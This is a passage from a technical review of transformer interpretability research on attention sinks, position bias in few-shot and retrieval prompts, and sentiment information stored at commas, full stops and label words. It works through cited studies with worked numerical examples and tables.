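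A sink can both suppress other tokens and add a shared bias, as a rough calculation with typical values shows. Suppose ordinary value vectors have a length of 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with one another, while the sink's vector has a length of 0.1 and a cosine of −0.2 with each of them. Suppose also that the head spreads its remaining weight evenly over many tokens. With a weight of 0.7, the sink cancels about 23% of the other tokens' contribution along their shared direction. With a weight of 0.9, it cancels 90%. Most of the sink's vector, a component of length 0.09, is at right angles to that direction and adds a constant to the output. Shrinking the whole vector, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone did, removes both effects. Their result is good evidence against a purely passive sink in Llama-3.1-8B, but it can't show whether the model depends on the cancellation or the constant. Removing the two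 parts of the vector separately would help to settle this.

### From a contribution to the label

A contribution weight compares a position with the output of one attention layer, and that output need not favour either label. If $u_{pos}$ and $u_{neg}$ are the vectors that the model uses at the end to score *positive* and *negative*, the direct effect of position $j$ on the gap between the two scores is approximately

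$$(u_{pos} - u_{neg}) \cdot a_{nj} v_j$$

This leaves out the final normalisation and the effects of later layers. Suppose that in the two-dimensional example the gap depends only on the second coordinate. Word B, with a contribution weight of 0.17, then accounts for the whole effect, and word A, with a contribution weight of 1.13, has no effect.

The attention output is also only one addition to the hidden state. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), Kobayashi and colleagues included the existing hidden state and the normalisation step in their measure. They found that attention between tokens changed the hidden states of BERT-like models less than researchers had assumed. A position can therefore contribute most of a layer's attention output even if that output changes the hidden state very little.

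The feed-forward networks that come next don't respond to changes in proportion to their size. A small contribution can strongly activate a unit, while a large one may fall in a direction that no unit responds to. Later heads may or may not copy the result to other positions. The removal tests include these effects, because zeroing the vectors changes everything computed afterwards. But the tests remove many tokens from many heads at once and rank them by averages over positions, so they don't establish that the contribution weights in the final-token row identify the words that decided one review's label.

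In the film-review profile, the task vector $\theta$ that Yang and colleagues add changes the value vector at the last position, so the last bin can contribute much more even if its attention weight stays the same. Since $\theta$ is the same for every review, this larger contribution does not necessarily help the model choose between the labels.

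## The start, middle and end of prompts with several examples

Researchers use "position bias" for three different things. The first is attention mass by position, which is what a binned profile shows. The second is attributed influence, a score for how much each position contributes to the model's output while the text stays the same. The third is how many predictions change when someone moves part of the prompt. In a film-review prompt with eight demonstrations, for example, the first demonstration could receive a lot of attention but have little influence, and moving it to the end could leave every prediction unchanged. "Recency effect" can also refer to attention, influence or predictions.

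### High attention on the first and last items of a list

Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Basin*, give the best evidence that attention by position can help to predict behaviour. (Yi and colleagues published the final version in 2026 at ACL, a conference on computational linguistics.) They tested ten open-weight models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and InternLM families. Each prompt had an instruction, a list of retrieved documents and a question. For each document $d$, they took the attention weights that the tokens of the question $q$ assign to the document's tokens, and averaged them:

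$$\alpha_d = \frac{1}{|q|\,|d|}\sum_{i \in q}\sum_{j \in d} a_{ij}$$

In all ten models, the documents at the start and end of the list received more attention per token than those in the middle. Yi and colleagues call this U-shape the attention basin and found it in lists of up to seven documents.

Several of the distortions in binned profiles don't affect this measure. The question comes after every document, so the causal mask gives all documents the same chance of receiving attention. Averaging per token removes the advantage of long documents. The instruction comes before the first document, so the attention sink on the first token of the prompt doesn't count towards any document.

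Yi and colleagues tested whether the U-shape depends on position alone by removing the punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]" from prompts with twenty documents. The U-shape disappeared even though the documents were still in a row between the instruction and the question, so position can't be the whole explanation. They conclude that models recognise the documents as a set and attend to its edges. The punctuation and labels may instead have attracted much of the attention themselves, as separators and full stops do in BERT. Removing one kind of marker at a time would help to distinguish between these explanations.

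Yi and colleagues then tested whether the attention each document received was related to accuracy. They used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and gave the models two relevant documents and one irrelevant one in all six orders. Accuracy was higher in the orders where the relevant documents received the most attention than in those where the irrelevant one did. In some cases it was even higher than with the relevant documents alone.

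AttnRank, a method for ordering documents, is also based on this result. It first measures a model's average attention to each position in the list, which takes about 400 sample prompts. It then puts the most relevant document in the position with the most attention, the second most relevant in the position with the second most, and so on. The table compares AttnRank with four simpler orders. The first two columns of results give accuracy on question answering, averaged over the ten models. The last column gives the score of one model, Code Llama, on tracking what a user wants in a conversation, where the prompt contains worked examples instead of documents.

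| Order | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Conversation tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.57% | 32.75% | 45.62% |
| Most relevant first | 42.63% | 32.85% | 46.36% |
| Most relevant last | 43.55% | 34.50% | 46.92% |
| Most relevant at both ends | 42.85% | 32.10% | 46.79% |
| By the model's attention profile | 44.72% | 34.72% | 47.20% |

Ordering by attention had the best average on all three tasks. On HotpotQA it was the best order for seven of the ten models, and for DeepSeek-LLM it was almost three points ahead of the next best. The method measures the profile without using the answers, so the profile contains some information about where a document will be most useful.

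However, the advantage over putting the most relevant item last is only 1.2 points on HotpotQA, 0.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 0.3 on conversation tracking, and the published tables give no margins of error. A general rule of putting the best documents at both ends, which the U-shape would seem to recommend, did slightly worse than a random order on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The gain apparently comes from using the particular model's profile, though on two of the three tasks most of it may come from placing relevant material close to the question.

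A document's content also affects attention much more than its position does. In random order, relevant documents received an average weight of 0.0222 per token and irrelevant ones 0.0058, almost a fourfold difference. AttnRank raised the average for relevant documents to 0.0236, an increase of about 6%.

These experiments change the order of the documents, and the attention changes as a consequence. Accuracy may improve because of the additional attention or because of something else that depends on position. Yi and colleagues offer a proof that the attention matters. If $P$ is the probability of the correct answer and $\bar\alpha$ is the attention to the document that contains it, averaged over layers, they derive

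$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial \bar\alpha} = P(1-P)\,\kappa, \qquad \kappa \propto |v|\cos\theta$$

where $v$ is the document's value vector and $\theta$ is the angle between this vector and the direction that raises the score of the correct answer. The proof then sets $\cos\theta$ to 1, so that the value vector points exactly in the helpful direction. With that assumption more attention must help. Without it, the effect could be zero or negative, as in the earlier examples of contribution weights.

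Yi and colleagues got the best accuracy when they ordered documents by attention in the shallowest layers, so AttnRank uses only the first layer. The key heads in the film-review profile are all in later layers, so the success of AttnRank doesn't show that an average over those heads would predict anything. Yi and colleagues also didn't test a classification task. The demonstrations in a few-shot review prompt do resemble a list of documents, with "Sentiment:" and a label at the end of each item, so a similar U-shape seems likely. However, a binned profile would mix it with attention to the first token and to the review itself.

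### Influence by position, layer by layer

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measure influence instead of attention. They use conductance, a score that researchers calculate from gradients. The calculation starts with an input in which every token vector is zero and moves in small steps to the real input. At each step, it multiplies the change in a position's hidden state by the sensitivity of the output score to that change. The conductance of position $s$ in layer $l$ is the total over all steps:

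$$C_l(s) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{l,s}} \cdot \frac{d h_{l,s}}{d\alpha}\; d\alpha$$

Here $f$ is the score of the predicted next token, $h_{l,s}$ is the hidden state, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the zero input) to 1 (the real input). For example, a model might have two positions whose hidden states are single numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and an output score of $3h_1 + h_2$. If $h_1$ goes from 0 to 1 and $h_2$ from 0 to 2, the conductances are 3 and 2, which add up to the total change in the score, 5. The first position therefore has 60% of the influence, even though its hidden state changed less. Conductance includes the effects of value vectors, feed-forward networks and all later layers, which attention weights leave out.

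Certain words tend to come at the start of a sentence, which could make the start look important. Rahimi and colleagues avoided this problem by moving a ten-word window through each text one word at a time, so that each word they counted occupied all ten positions. They had GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B predict the next word in two spoken stories, three Wikipedia articles, three scientific abstracts, and a version of one of the stories with its words shuffled.

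The average profile of each layer was almost the same for every text, including the scrambled one, with correlations above 0.99. The shape therefore comes from the model and doesn't show which words in a particular text matter. The last two of the ten positions had about 30% to 40% of the influence in early layers, compared with the 20% they would have if influence were even. Their share rose with depth until the last word had nearly all of the influence. The first two positions had more than 25% in the early layers of Llama-3-8B and GPT-Neo, but less in later layers. In Phi-2 their share was low throughout. The dip in influence in the middle was clearer with windows of fifty words.

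The rise towards the end is partly inevitable. A model calculates its prediction from the final hidden state of the last position, so no other position can have any conductance in the last layer. In the prompt about the delightful film, the colon would have all of it, even though the evidence about the film came from *delight*. A recency effect in late-layer conductance therefore shows where the information is, not which words it came from. The early layers are a better guide to the words, because each hidden state there still holds mostly information from its own token. In those layers the recency effect is moderate, and two of the four models also favour the start.

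Attention and conductance follow almost opposite patterns over depth. In Llama-2-7B, the sink on the first token appears only after the first two layers. Conductance at the start of the window is highest in the early layers and then falls. The contrast is especially sharp for Llama-3-8B, since nearly all of its heads have a sink. Part of the difference could come from the BOS token, which doesn't belong to any word and so would fall outside the ten positions. Rahimi and colleagues did not measure attention on the same windows, so the size of the difference is unknown. But the difference fits the evidence that the first token contributes much less than expected from its attention weights.

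They also found that content words, such as nouns and verbs, had a larger share of their conductance at the start of the window than function words, such as *the* and *of*, which had a larger share at the end. Both differences appeared in all four models but faded towards the last layer. This is mildly reassuring for a classifier, since the words that express an opinion are mostly content words and come well before the label in a zero-shot prompt.

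### Why depth favours the first token

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of how a causal mask alone can favour the start of a prompt. The theory treats the mask as a network in which information can pass from each token to itself and to later tokens.

To follow information through several layers, researchers multiply the layers' attention matrices together, a method known as attention rollout:

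$$P = A^{(T)} A^{(T-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

Each row of $A^{(t)}$ contains one position's attention weights in layer $t$. The entry $P_{nj}$ is the share of the last position's final content that comes from token $j$, if each layer only replaces every hidden state with a weighted average.

In a nine-token prompt where all heads attend evenly, the last position gets 11% of its content from the first token after one layer. This share rises to 31% after two layers, because the other eight tokens already contain some of the first token's content by then. It reaches 71% after four layers and 97% after eight. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the weights, the first token's share approaches 100% exponentially fast as layers are added. This can happen without an attention sink or a preference in the training data.

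Large models use text after the first token, although the theory predicts that, with their dozens of layers, they should ignore almost all of it. MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* describes an experiment in which Wu's team varied the position of the correct answer in a text and asked models to retrieve it. Accuracy was highest when the answer was at the start, fell towards the middle and recovered a little near the end. Other researchers had reported this "lost in the middle" pattern for long inputs. The theory does explain the advantage of the start.

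The missing part is the residual connection, the path by which each layer adds its output to the existing hidden state instead of replacing it. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, include it by mixing attention with a matrix $I$ that leaves every position as it was:

$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\, I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}, \qquad P = R^{(T)} \cdots R^{(1)}$$

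$\lambda_t$ is the share of the mixture that comes from attention in layer $t$. An earlier version of the paper estimates it by dividing the length of the attention output by the sum of that length and the length of the existing hidden state. $\lambda_t$ falls with depth in most of the models. Attention rollout had long included a residual connection, but usually gave it a fixed share of one half.

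The table below shows how much this changes the nine-token example. Each value is the percentage of the last position's content that comes from one token, calculated for 32 layers of even attention.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With residual connection, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 52 | 16 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

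The attention weights are the same in both rows and are not skewed toward either end. With the residual connection, the last token keeps some of its own content, and the profile becomes a lopsided U.

Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that the causal mask moves influence towards the start with each layer, while stronger residual connections and position encodings that favour nearby tokens move it towards the end. A stronger residual connection does this by keeping more of the last position's content in place. ALiBi, one of these position encodings, lowers each token's score in proportion to its distance.

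They also prove when a collapse would happen in a model with infinitely many layers. If the sum of the $\lambda_t$ values is finite, later tokens keep some influence. If it is infinite, the first token ends up with all the influence. A constant $\lambda$ of 0.1 gives an infinite sum, so the U-shape in the table would eventually disappear as layers were added. Real models have a fixed number of layers, and the proof doesn't establish which case would apply if someone kept adding more. For these models, the useful part of the theory is its prediction at their actual depth.

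That prediction is quite accurate. Herasimchyk and colleagues compared it with measured influence in 30 combinations of models and datasets. They calculated how far influence would have to move along the prompt to turn one profile into the other. This distance averaged 0.62 for attention alone and 0.09 with the residual connection. In the earlier version, they estimated influence in BLOOM-176B, a model with 70 layers, from the size of the gradient for each token's vector, and they left the content of the text out of the prediction. The rank correlation between predicted and measured influence was 0.91, against −0.57 for attention alone.

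A U-shaped average is therefore the normal result for these models, and finding one on film reviews would not show that the openings and endings of reviews are especially informative. But the theory leaves out feed-forward networks and normalisation. For models with RoPE, the position encoding used in Llama, Herasimchyk and colleagues had to add the value and output matrices to the attention weights. Their profiles are also averages over many texts, so they can't show which words decided a particular label.

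The U-shape that the theory attributes to architecture is different from the attention basin. The theory describes influence through all layers and over the whole prompt, with the instruction at one end and the question at the other. The attention basin concerns direct attention to the documents between them. A model could keep the first U-shape and lose the second, so the architectural explanation is compatible with Yi and colleagues' finding that the basin disappeared when they removed punctuation and labels without changing the model.

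### Moving the demonstrations

Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, studied behaviour directly by moving a block of five demonstrations within the prompt. They tested ten models from the Qwen, Llama 3, Mistral and Cohere families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Prompts for these chat models consist of a system prompt with general instructions and a user message with the text to classify or the question. They placed the block at the start or end of either part. The demonstrations come before the text to classify in every position except the end of the user message, where they come after it.

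Cobbina and Zhou use two metrics. Accuracy change is the accuracy with demonstrations minus the accuracy without them. Prediction change is the share of answers that change when the demonstrations are moved from their usual place at the start of the user message. Both are needed because gains and losses can cancel out in the accuracy change. On AG News, a collection of news articles to sort into four topics, adding demonstrations at the end of the user message changed 7.0% of Llama3-3B's zero-shot answers from wrong to right and 8.5% from right to wrong. Accuracy therefore fell by only 1.5 points, although 15.5% of the answers had changed.

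The table shows the ten models' average accuracy in percent. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. ARC and MMLU are multiple-choice tests, which Cobbina and Zhou count as classification.

| Place of the demonstrations | AG News | MNLI | ARC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of system prompt | 80.4 | 34.1 | 79.5 | 68.9 |
| End of system prompt | 80.5 | 34.0 | 81.0 | 69.5 |
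| Start of user message | 79.6 | 33.3 | 79.7 | 68.7 |
| End of user message | 77.3 | 33.0 | 74.0 | 45.2 |

Cobbina and Zhou conclude that demonstrations work best early in the prompt, but the averages support only the narrower claim that demonstrations should come before the question. On MMLU, placing them last, after the question, was significantly worse than each of the three earlier positions. The differences among those three were small and not significant.

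AG News is the closest of these tasks to classifying film reviews, and its average combines very different results for different models. Moving the block from the start to the end of the user message lowered the accuracy of Qwen-1.5B from 69% to 56% and that of Cohere-32B from 86% to 77%. The other eight models averaged 80% in both places. Qwen-1.5B was the most sensitive, with up to 45.5% of its predictions changing when the block moved. Each accuracy comes from samples of 200 texts, so a difference of two or three points for a single model could easily be chance.

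The MNLI results are very weak evidence about placement. With three possible answers, guessing gives 33% accuracy, and no model exceeded 36% with any placement. Either the models couldn't do the task with these prompts or the scoring program failed to recognise their answers.

Something similar may explain much of the drop on MMLU. Cohere-8B scored 93% with the demonstrations at the start of the user message and 5% with them at the end. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so 5% suggests that the model mostly stopped giving a recognisable answer to the question. When the prompt ends with a demonstration and its answer, the model may continue the list or respond to the wrong item. If so, position would have a large effect on the model's behaviour, but the low score would not be evidence that the model had ignored the question's content.

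The reported gains over zero-shot prompts also call for caution, because two tables disagree about the MMLU baseline. One gives an average zero-shot accuracy of 34%, while the per-model changes in the other imply about 68%. Comparisons between the four places don't depend on this figure, but they do combine two changes, since moving the block from the user message to the system prompt alters its role as well as its position.

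These results would have been hard to predict from attention alone. Demonstrations at the end of the user message are next to the place where the model produces its answer, so a recency effect in attention, like that of the key heads in the film-review profile, would give them more weight. Yet this was the worst position on average. The causal mask may be one reason, because when the text to classify comes first, its tokens can't attend to any demonstration, and the model has to process the text without knowing from the examples what to look for.

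Larger models generally changed fewer of their answers, but the best place for the demonstrations varied by model and task. Across all eight tasks in the study, including summaries and arithmetic, Llama3-70B did best most often with the demonstrations at the start of the user message, which is closer to the question than where the smaller models usually did best.

Moving a whole block leaves the order of the labels inside it unchanged, and that order can matter too. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that GPT-3 tends to predict labels that appear often or near the end of the prompt. Correcting for these and other biases raised the accuracy of GPT-3 and GPT-2 by up to 30 percentage points. In a film-review prompt with one negative demonstration followed by one positive one, this recency effect would push the prediction for every review towards *positive*, and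 swapping the demonstrations would push it towards *negative*. A binned profile could look the same for both orders, because it records how much attention the last demonstration receives but not its label.

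## Label words and punctuation that carry the meaning of earlier text

After a few layers, the hidden state at a position such as a comma can hold information from earlier words, and a later head that attends to the comma copies that information. A binned profile still counts the weight as attention to the comma, even though the copied information came from earlier words.

Suppose that one number in each hidden state tracks sentiment in the prompt "A delight from start to finish, set in Lyon. Sentiment:". The number starts at 2 for *delight* and 0 for every other token. In an early layer, a head at the comma puts 0.6 of its weight on *delight*, which adds 1.2 to the comma's number. In a later layer, a head at the final colon puts 0.5 on the comma, 0.05 on *delight* and the rest on BOS. The colon's number becomes 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.7, which favours the label *positive*.

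The comma received ten times as much attention as *delight*, but all of the 0.7 originally came from *delight*. If *delight* were replaced with *bore*, which starts at −2, the same attention weights would give −0.7.

### Sentiment stored at commas

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found this kind of storage in GPT-2 and Pythia models. They first used five methods to look for a direction in the hidden states that separates positive from negative adjectives. In GPT-2 Small, the five directions were similar, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99.

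They then traced how GPT-2 Small completes short invented reviews that end with "Conclusion: This movie is". Nine attention heads are responsible for most of this behavior. Some copy sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the word *movie* near the end. Later heads read the sentiment both directly from the adjective and verb and indirectly from *movie*.

To compare the two routes, Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8B stories in which one person loves parties, another hates them, and the model has to predict how one of them feels about a gala. They replaced value vectors with those from a story with the opposite preferences, and measured how much the gap between the scores for *excited* and *nervous* changed. They kept the attention weights fixed so heads could not shift attention away from the altered commas. Replacing the vectors for the whole phrases, commas included, reduced the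 gap by 75%. Replacing only the words before the commas reduced it by 38%, and only the two commas by 37%.

Information stored at punctuation mattered more over longer distances. In a version with full stops, replacing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrases when no irrelevant text followed the phrases. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each phrase, the ratio was 1.15. The indirect route through punctuation may therefore matter less in a short review than in a long prompt.

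They also tested Pythia-2.8B on real film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of SST-2, with "Review Sentiment:" added at the end. They kept only reviews that had at least one comma and that the model classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%.

| Change to the hidden states | Fall in the gap between label scores | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the sentiment direction at every token | 71% | 38 points |
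| Remove random directions at every token | under 1% | under 1 point |
| Remove the sentiment direction at commas only | 18% | 18 points |
| Replace each comma's state with the average comma's | 17% | 19 points |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Removing the direction everywhere eliminated 38 of the 50 points above chance, and removing it only at commas eliminated 18, so nearly half of the direction's effect on accuracy depended on the commas. This is strong evidence that a model attending to punctuation can be attending to the content of a review, though the share would presumably be smaller in a sample that included reviews without commas. Repeating the ablation at an equal number of other neutral words, such as *the*, would show whether commas have a larger effect than those words.

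*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether a single direction captures sentiment, since such directions can vary with the data used to find them. This seems to matter little for the commas, because replacing their entire hidden state did hardly more damage than removing one direction from it.

### Demonstrations gathered at label words

In a few-shot prompt, the label after each demonstration is another place where information can collect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) propose in *Label Words are Anchors* that early layers gather information from each demonstration at its label word, and that late layers pass it to the last position. They tested GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on SST-2 and three other classification tasks.

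They began with a score for each connection between two positions:

$$I_{ij}^{l} = \left| \sum_h a_{ij}^{l,h}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_{ij}^{l,h}} \right|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability. A connection scores highly if it has a large attention weight and the loss is sensitive to that weight. In the early layers of GPT2-XL, connections from a demonstration's text to its label word scored highly. In the late layers, connections from the label words to the last position scored highest.

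Wang and colleagues tested the early step by zeroing the attention weights from label words to all earlier positions, five layers at a time. They used 1,000 test texts and one demonstration per class, and measured how often the predicted label stayed the same and how much the five most likely next words overlapped with the original five. Blocking this attention in the first five layers lowered both measures substantially. Blocking it in the last five made almost no difference, and neither did blocking attention from the same number of randomly chosen other words. The paper gives the sizes of these effects only in charts.

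One AG News example shows why they needed the second measure. With the first five layers blocked, *World* was still the most likely of the four labels. But the list of the five most likely next words now began with a line break and *The* instead of *World* and *Technology*. Some of the damage therefore seems to come from losing the information that the answer should be a label.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues kept only the demonstrations' hidden states at the label words and at formatting such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". The table gives percentages averaged over the four tasks. "Same label" is the share of predictions that matched those from the full prompt.

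| Kept from the demonstrations | GPT2-XL, same label | GPT2-XL, accuracy | GPT-J, same label | GPT-J, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 51.9 | 100 | 56.8 |
| Label words and formatting, as hidden states | 79.5 | 45.0 | 89.1 | 55.6 |
| Label words and formatting, as plain text | 51.1 | 38.8 | 53.5 | 40.8 |
| Random words and formatting, as hidden states | 49.0 | 40.0 | 49.0 | 31.5 |
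| Best of 20 random sets | 57.5 | 41.7 | 71.1 | 52.3 |

The second and third rows contain the same tokens and differ only in whether the hidden states include what earlier layers gathered from the demonstrations. In GPT-J, this made a difference of 15 points. The evidence that only the label words store this information is weaker. The best random set came within about three points of the label words' accuracy in GPT-J, so other words evidently hold some of the same information. The label words also didn't work without the formatting tokens, which may store part of it too.

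For the late step, Wang and colleagues compared the last position's attention to each label word with the model's predicted label. In late layers, the area under the ROC curve was close to 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. This means, roughly, that if the model labels one review positive and another negative, the first will have more attention on the word *Positive* about 80% of the time.

Attention weights here correlate with the answer, but a binned profile would probably not show this. In a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative predictions, the extra attention to *Positive* in one half and to *Negative* in the other would largely average out. The correlation also does not show whether the attention causes the prediction, because the hidden state at the last position may already favour *positive* and may match the key at the word *Positive* for that reason.

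Wang and colleagues also trained a multiplier for the attention to each label word, using four extra labelled examples per class. Average accuracy in GPT2-XL rose from 51.9% to 68.6%, so attention to label words can influence predictions. However, some of the gain must come from what the multipliers learned from the extra examples.

Most of this evidence comes from small models from 2019 and 2021. To check a larger model, Wang and colleagues gave LLaMA-33B film reviews with the labels *A* and *B* in place of *Positive* and *Negative*. It reached 83% accuracy with eight demonstrations per class, and blocking the label words from attending to earlier text again had the largest effect in the early layers. In Llama models, however, this block may also turn the label word into a sink, as happened when Li and colleagues stopped an ordinary token from attending to earlier tokens.

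### How general the storage is

Two later studies fit the idea that minor words collect context. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from the hidden states of a single token. In OPT, Phi and Llama models, reconstruction worked best from punctuation and words such as *the*, and worst from nouns. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) suggests that frequent words with vague meanings may need to absorb more from their context to contribute to the output, because they carry little information of their own.

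A decoder can recover information that the model never uses, so reconstruction isn't evidence that the information influences predictions. Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted punctuation from the prompts. Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.4 points on MMLU and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on a test of facts scattered through long texts. Deleting a comma may remove information stored at that position, but it also changes the text and may make the sentence harder to process.

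In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested the stored information more directly and found large differences between models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set the hidden states of either full stops and question marks or all other tokens to zero, one layer at a time. They call punctuation necessary if accuracy collapses in the first case, and sufficient if it stays high in the second.

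Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, one of DeepSeek's 24, and none of Gemma's. The GPT-2 result is less striking because the question mark alone was sufficient in its last five layers. The question mark ends the prompt, so the model predicts the answer from the question mark's hidden state anyway. Full stops were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4.

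Swapping hidden states between prompts gives better evidence about full stops. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the first full stop of one prompt with that from another, then asked the model about the fact stated before the full stop. If the full stop stores that fact, the model should answer with the fact from the other prompt. DeepSeek did so about 20% of the time when the swap was made in the first layers, about 60% at layer 4, and about 20% in later layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but swapping made almost no difference in Gemma.

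In both models with a peak, swapping the whole first sentence stopped working at about the same depth. By then the fact had apparently moved from the words to the full stop, and it soon moved on. Attention to a full stop may therefore pass on different content in neighbouring layers of the same model, and an attention profile averaged over layers combines that content.

### Full stops and line breaks as attention sinks

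Attention to punctuation can also have little to do with the text. In *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for sinks beyond the first token in Llama2-7B-chat, using 100 samples from each of 18 datasets, including classification and multiple-choice tasks. They counted a token as a sink in a head if its average attention was more than five times an even share. The start marker made up 48.2% of these cases, full stops 28.5%, line breaks 18.9% and colons 1.9%. The fragment *iment*, presumably the end of *Sentiment*, made up 0.1%, so the answer cue of a film-review prompt can contain sinks.

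Yu and colleagues say these tokens have little meaning, but they judge this by the token itself. A full stop has little meaning as a word even when its hidden state summarises the sentence before it. Their intervention is better evidence that the model doesn't need most of these sinks as summaries. In one head at a time, they reduced the attention to later sinks, gave the difference to the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights, and measured accuracy on MMLU. Accuracy improved in more than 76.8% of cases, whereas it should usually have fallen if the sinks had mostly been summaries that the model needed.

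The changes were small, though, and the largest fall for a single head was 0.39%. Every head was tested on the same questions, so a few questions that happened to benefit could account for many of the improvements. Choosing suitable heads on separate samples and adjusting them together raised the model's average on seven multiple-choice tasks from 62.1% to 63.8%.

Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, describe tokens that become sinks only partway through the model. In a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, tokens at positions such as 1,120 and 2,768 behaved normally up to layer 22. The feed-forward network in that layer then gave them a very large hidden state, pointing in nearly the same direction as BOS's, with short key and value vectors. These secondary sinks typically formed on tokens with little meaning and lasted 2 to 22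 layers.

A token of this kind could store a summary in the early layers and then mostly stop being useful for that once it becomes a sink. Wong and colleagues do not settle how this affects the model's output. They found secondary sinks mainly in Qwen models and their derivatives, on long mathematical solutions, and found few or none in small base models. It is therefore uncertain whether secondary sinks occur in film-review prompts.

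The first full stop may be a more relevant case for short reviews. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B it has the same kind of extreme values as the first token. In the prompt "This film is a delight. Sentiment:", the first full stop is the one after *delight*, so in this model it is more likely to be an attention sink than a summary of the earlier text. Tigges and colleagues found their summaries in other model families.

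Grouping tokens by type can hide the difference between the first-token sink and punctuation that summarizes earlier text. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *LayerCake* that the first answer token in Llama 2 7B attends most to punctuation in layers 0 to 4, and that blocking this attention lowers accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right sentence ending. But they count the start marker as punctuation, so the drop could come from losing the first-token sink, the summaries at commas and full stops, or both.

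### Telling a summary from a sink

A high attention weight looks the same in both cases, but three tests should give different results.

| Test at a comma | If it is a summary | If it is a sink |
|---|---|---|
| Compare its value vectors in favourable and critical reviews | They differ | They are nearly the same, and usually short |
| Replace its hidden state with the average over many commas | The preference for the correct label weakens | Little changes |
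| Swap in its hidden state from a review with the opposite label | The prediction moves towards the other label | Little changes |

A value vector's length is only a first indication, since a long vector can be the same in every review. How the vector differs between reviews is more informative.

The effect of an ablation depends on what replaces the original hidden state. Setting a sink's hidden state to zero can do great damage just by shifting attention to the other tokens, as removing the first token does. Replacing each comma's state with the average for commas keeps what all commas have in common and removes only what differs between reviews. The 19-point fall after this replacement is therefore better evidence that commas summarize earlier text than the effects of zeroing in the logic puzzles.

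Swapping is the most specific of the three tests. In the review from Lyon, replacing the comma with an average comma from an equal mix of favourable and critical reviews would set its sentiment number to 0, leaving the colon with only the 0.1 that came directly from *delight*. Swapping in a comma from an equally critical review would set that number to −1.2, so the colon would end up at −0.6 + 0.1 = −0.5 and the prediction would change to *negative*.

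A swap that has no effect is harder to interpret. The chosen layer may come before the information reaches the comma or after it has moved to later positions, as the narrow peak at layer 4 in DeepSeek suggests. Later heads may also collect the sentiment again from the original words. Testing several layers reduces the first problem, and swapping the comma and the words separately and together helps with the second.

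### Tracing the mixing with attention rollout

Attention rollout, the product of attention matrices that the theories of position bias use, can also trace the mixing within a single prompt. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced it in the form with a fixed residual share of one half:

$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2} A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

The weights in $A^{(l)}$ are averages over heads. For example, a two-layer model might process a prompt of three tokens: *delight*, a comma and a colon. In layer 1, the comma puts 0.8 of its weight on *delight* and 0.2 on itself, while the other two tokens attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the colon puts 0.8 on the comma and 0.2 on itself. The table tracks the colon's row.

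| | *delight* | Comma | Colon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in layer 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| After adding the residual connection | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Rollout over both layers | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

The 0.16 is the colon's attention weight on the comma (0.4) multiplied by the comma's attention weight on *delight* (0.4). Rollout thus reveals a connection that the last layer's attention does not show. It also assigns 0.24 to the comma's original vector and 0.60 to the colon's, although both vectors are the same in every review and only *delight* can favour a label.

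Rollout ignores value vectors, so it can't distinguish tokens that summarize earlier text from attention sinks. If the comma's value vector in layer 2 were zero, nothing from *delight* would reach the colon, but rollout would still give 0.16. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the method as describing propagation under its own approximation, not how the hidden states change.

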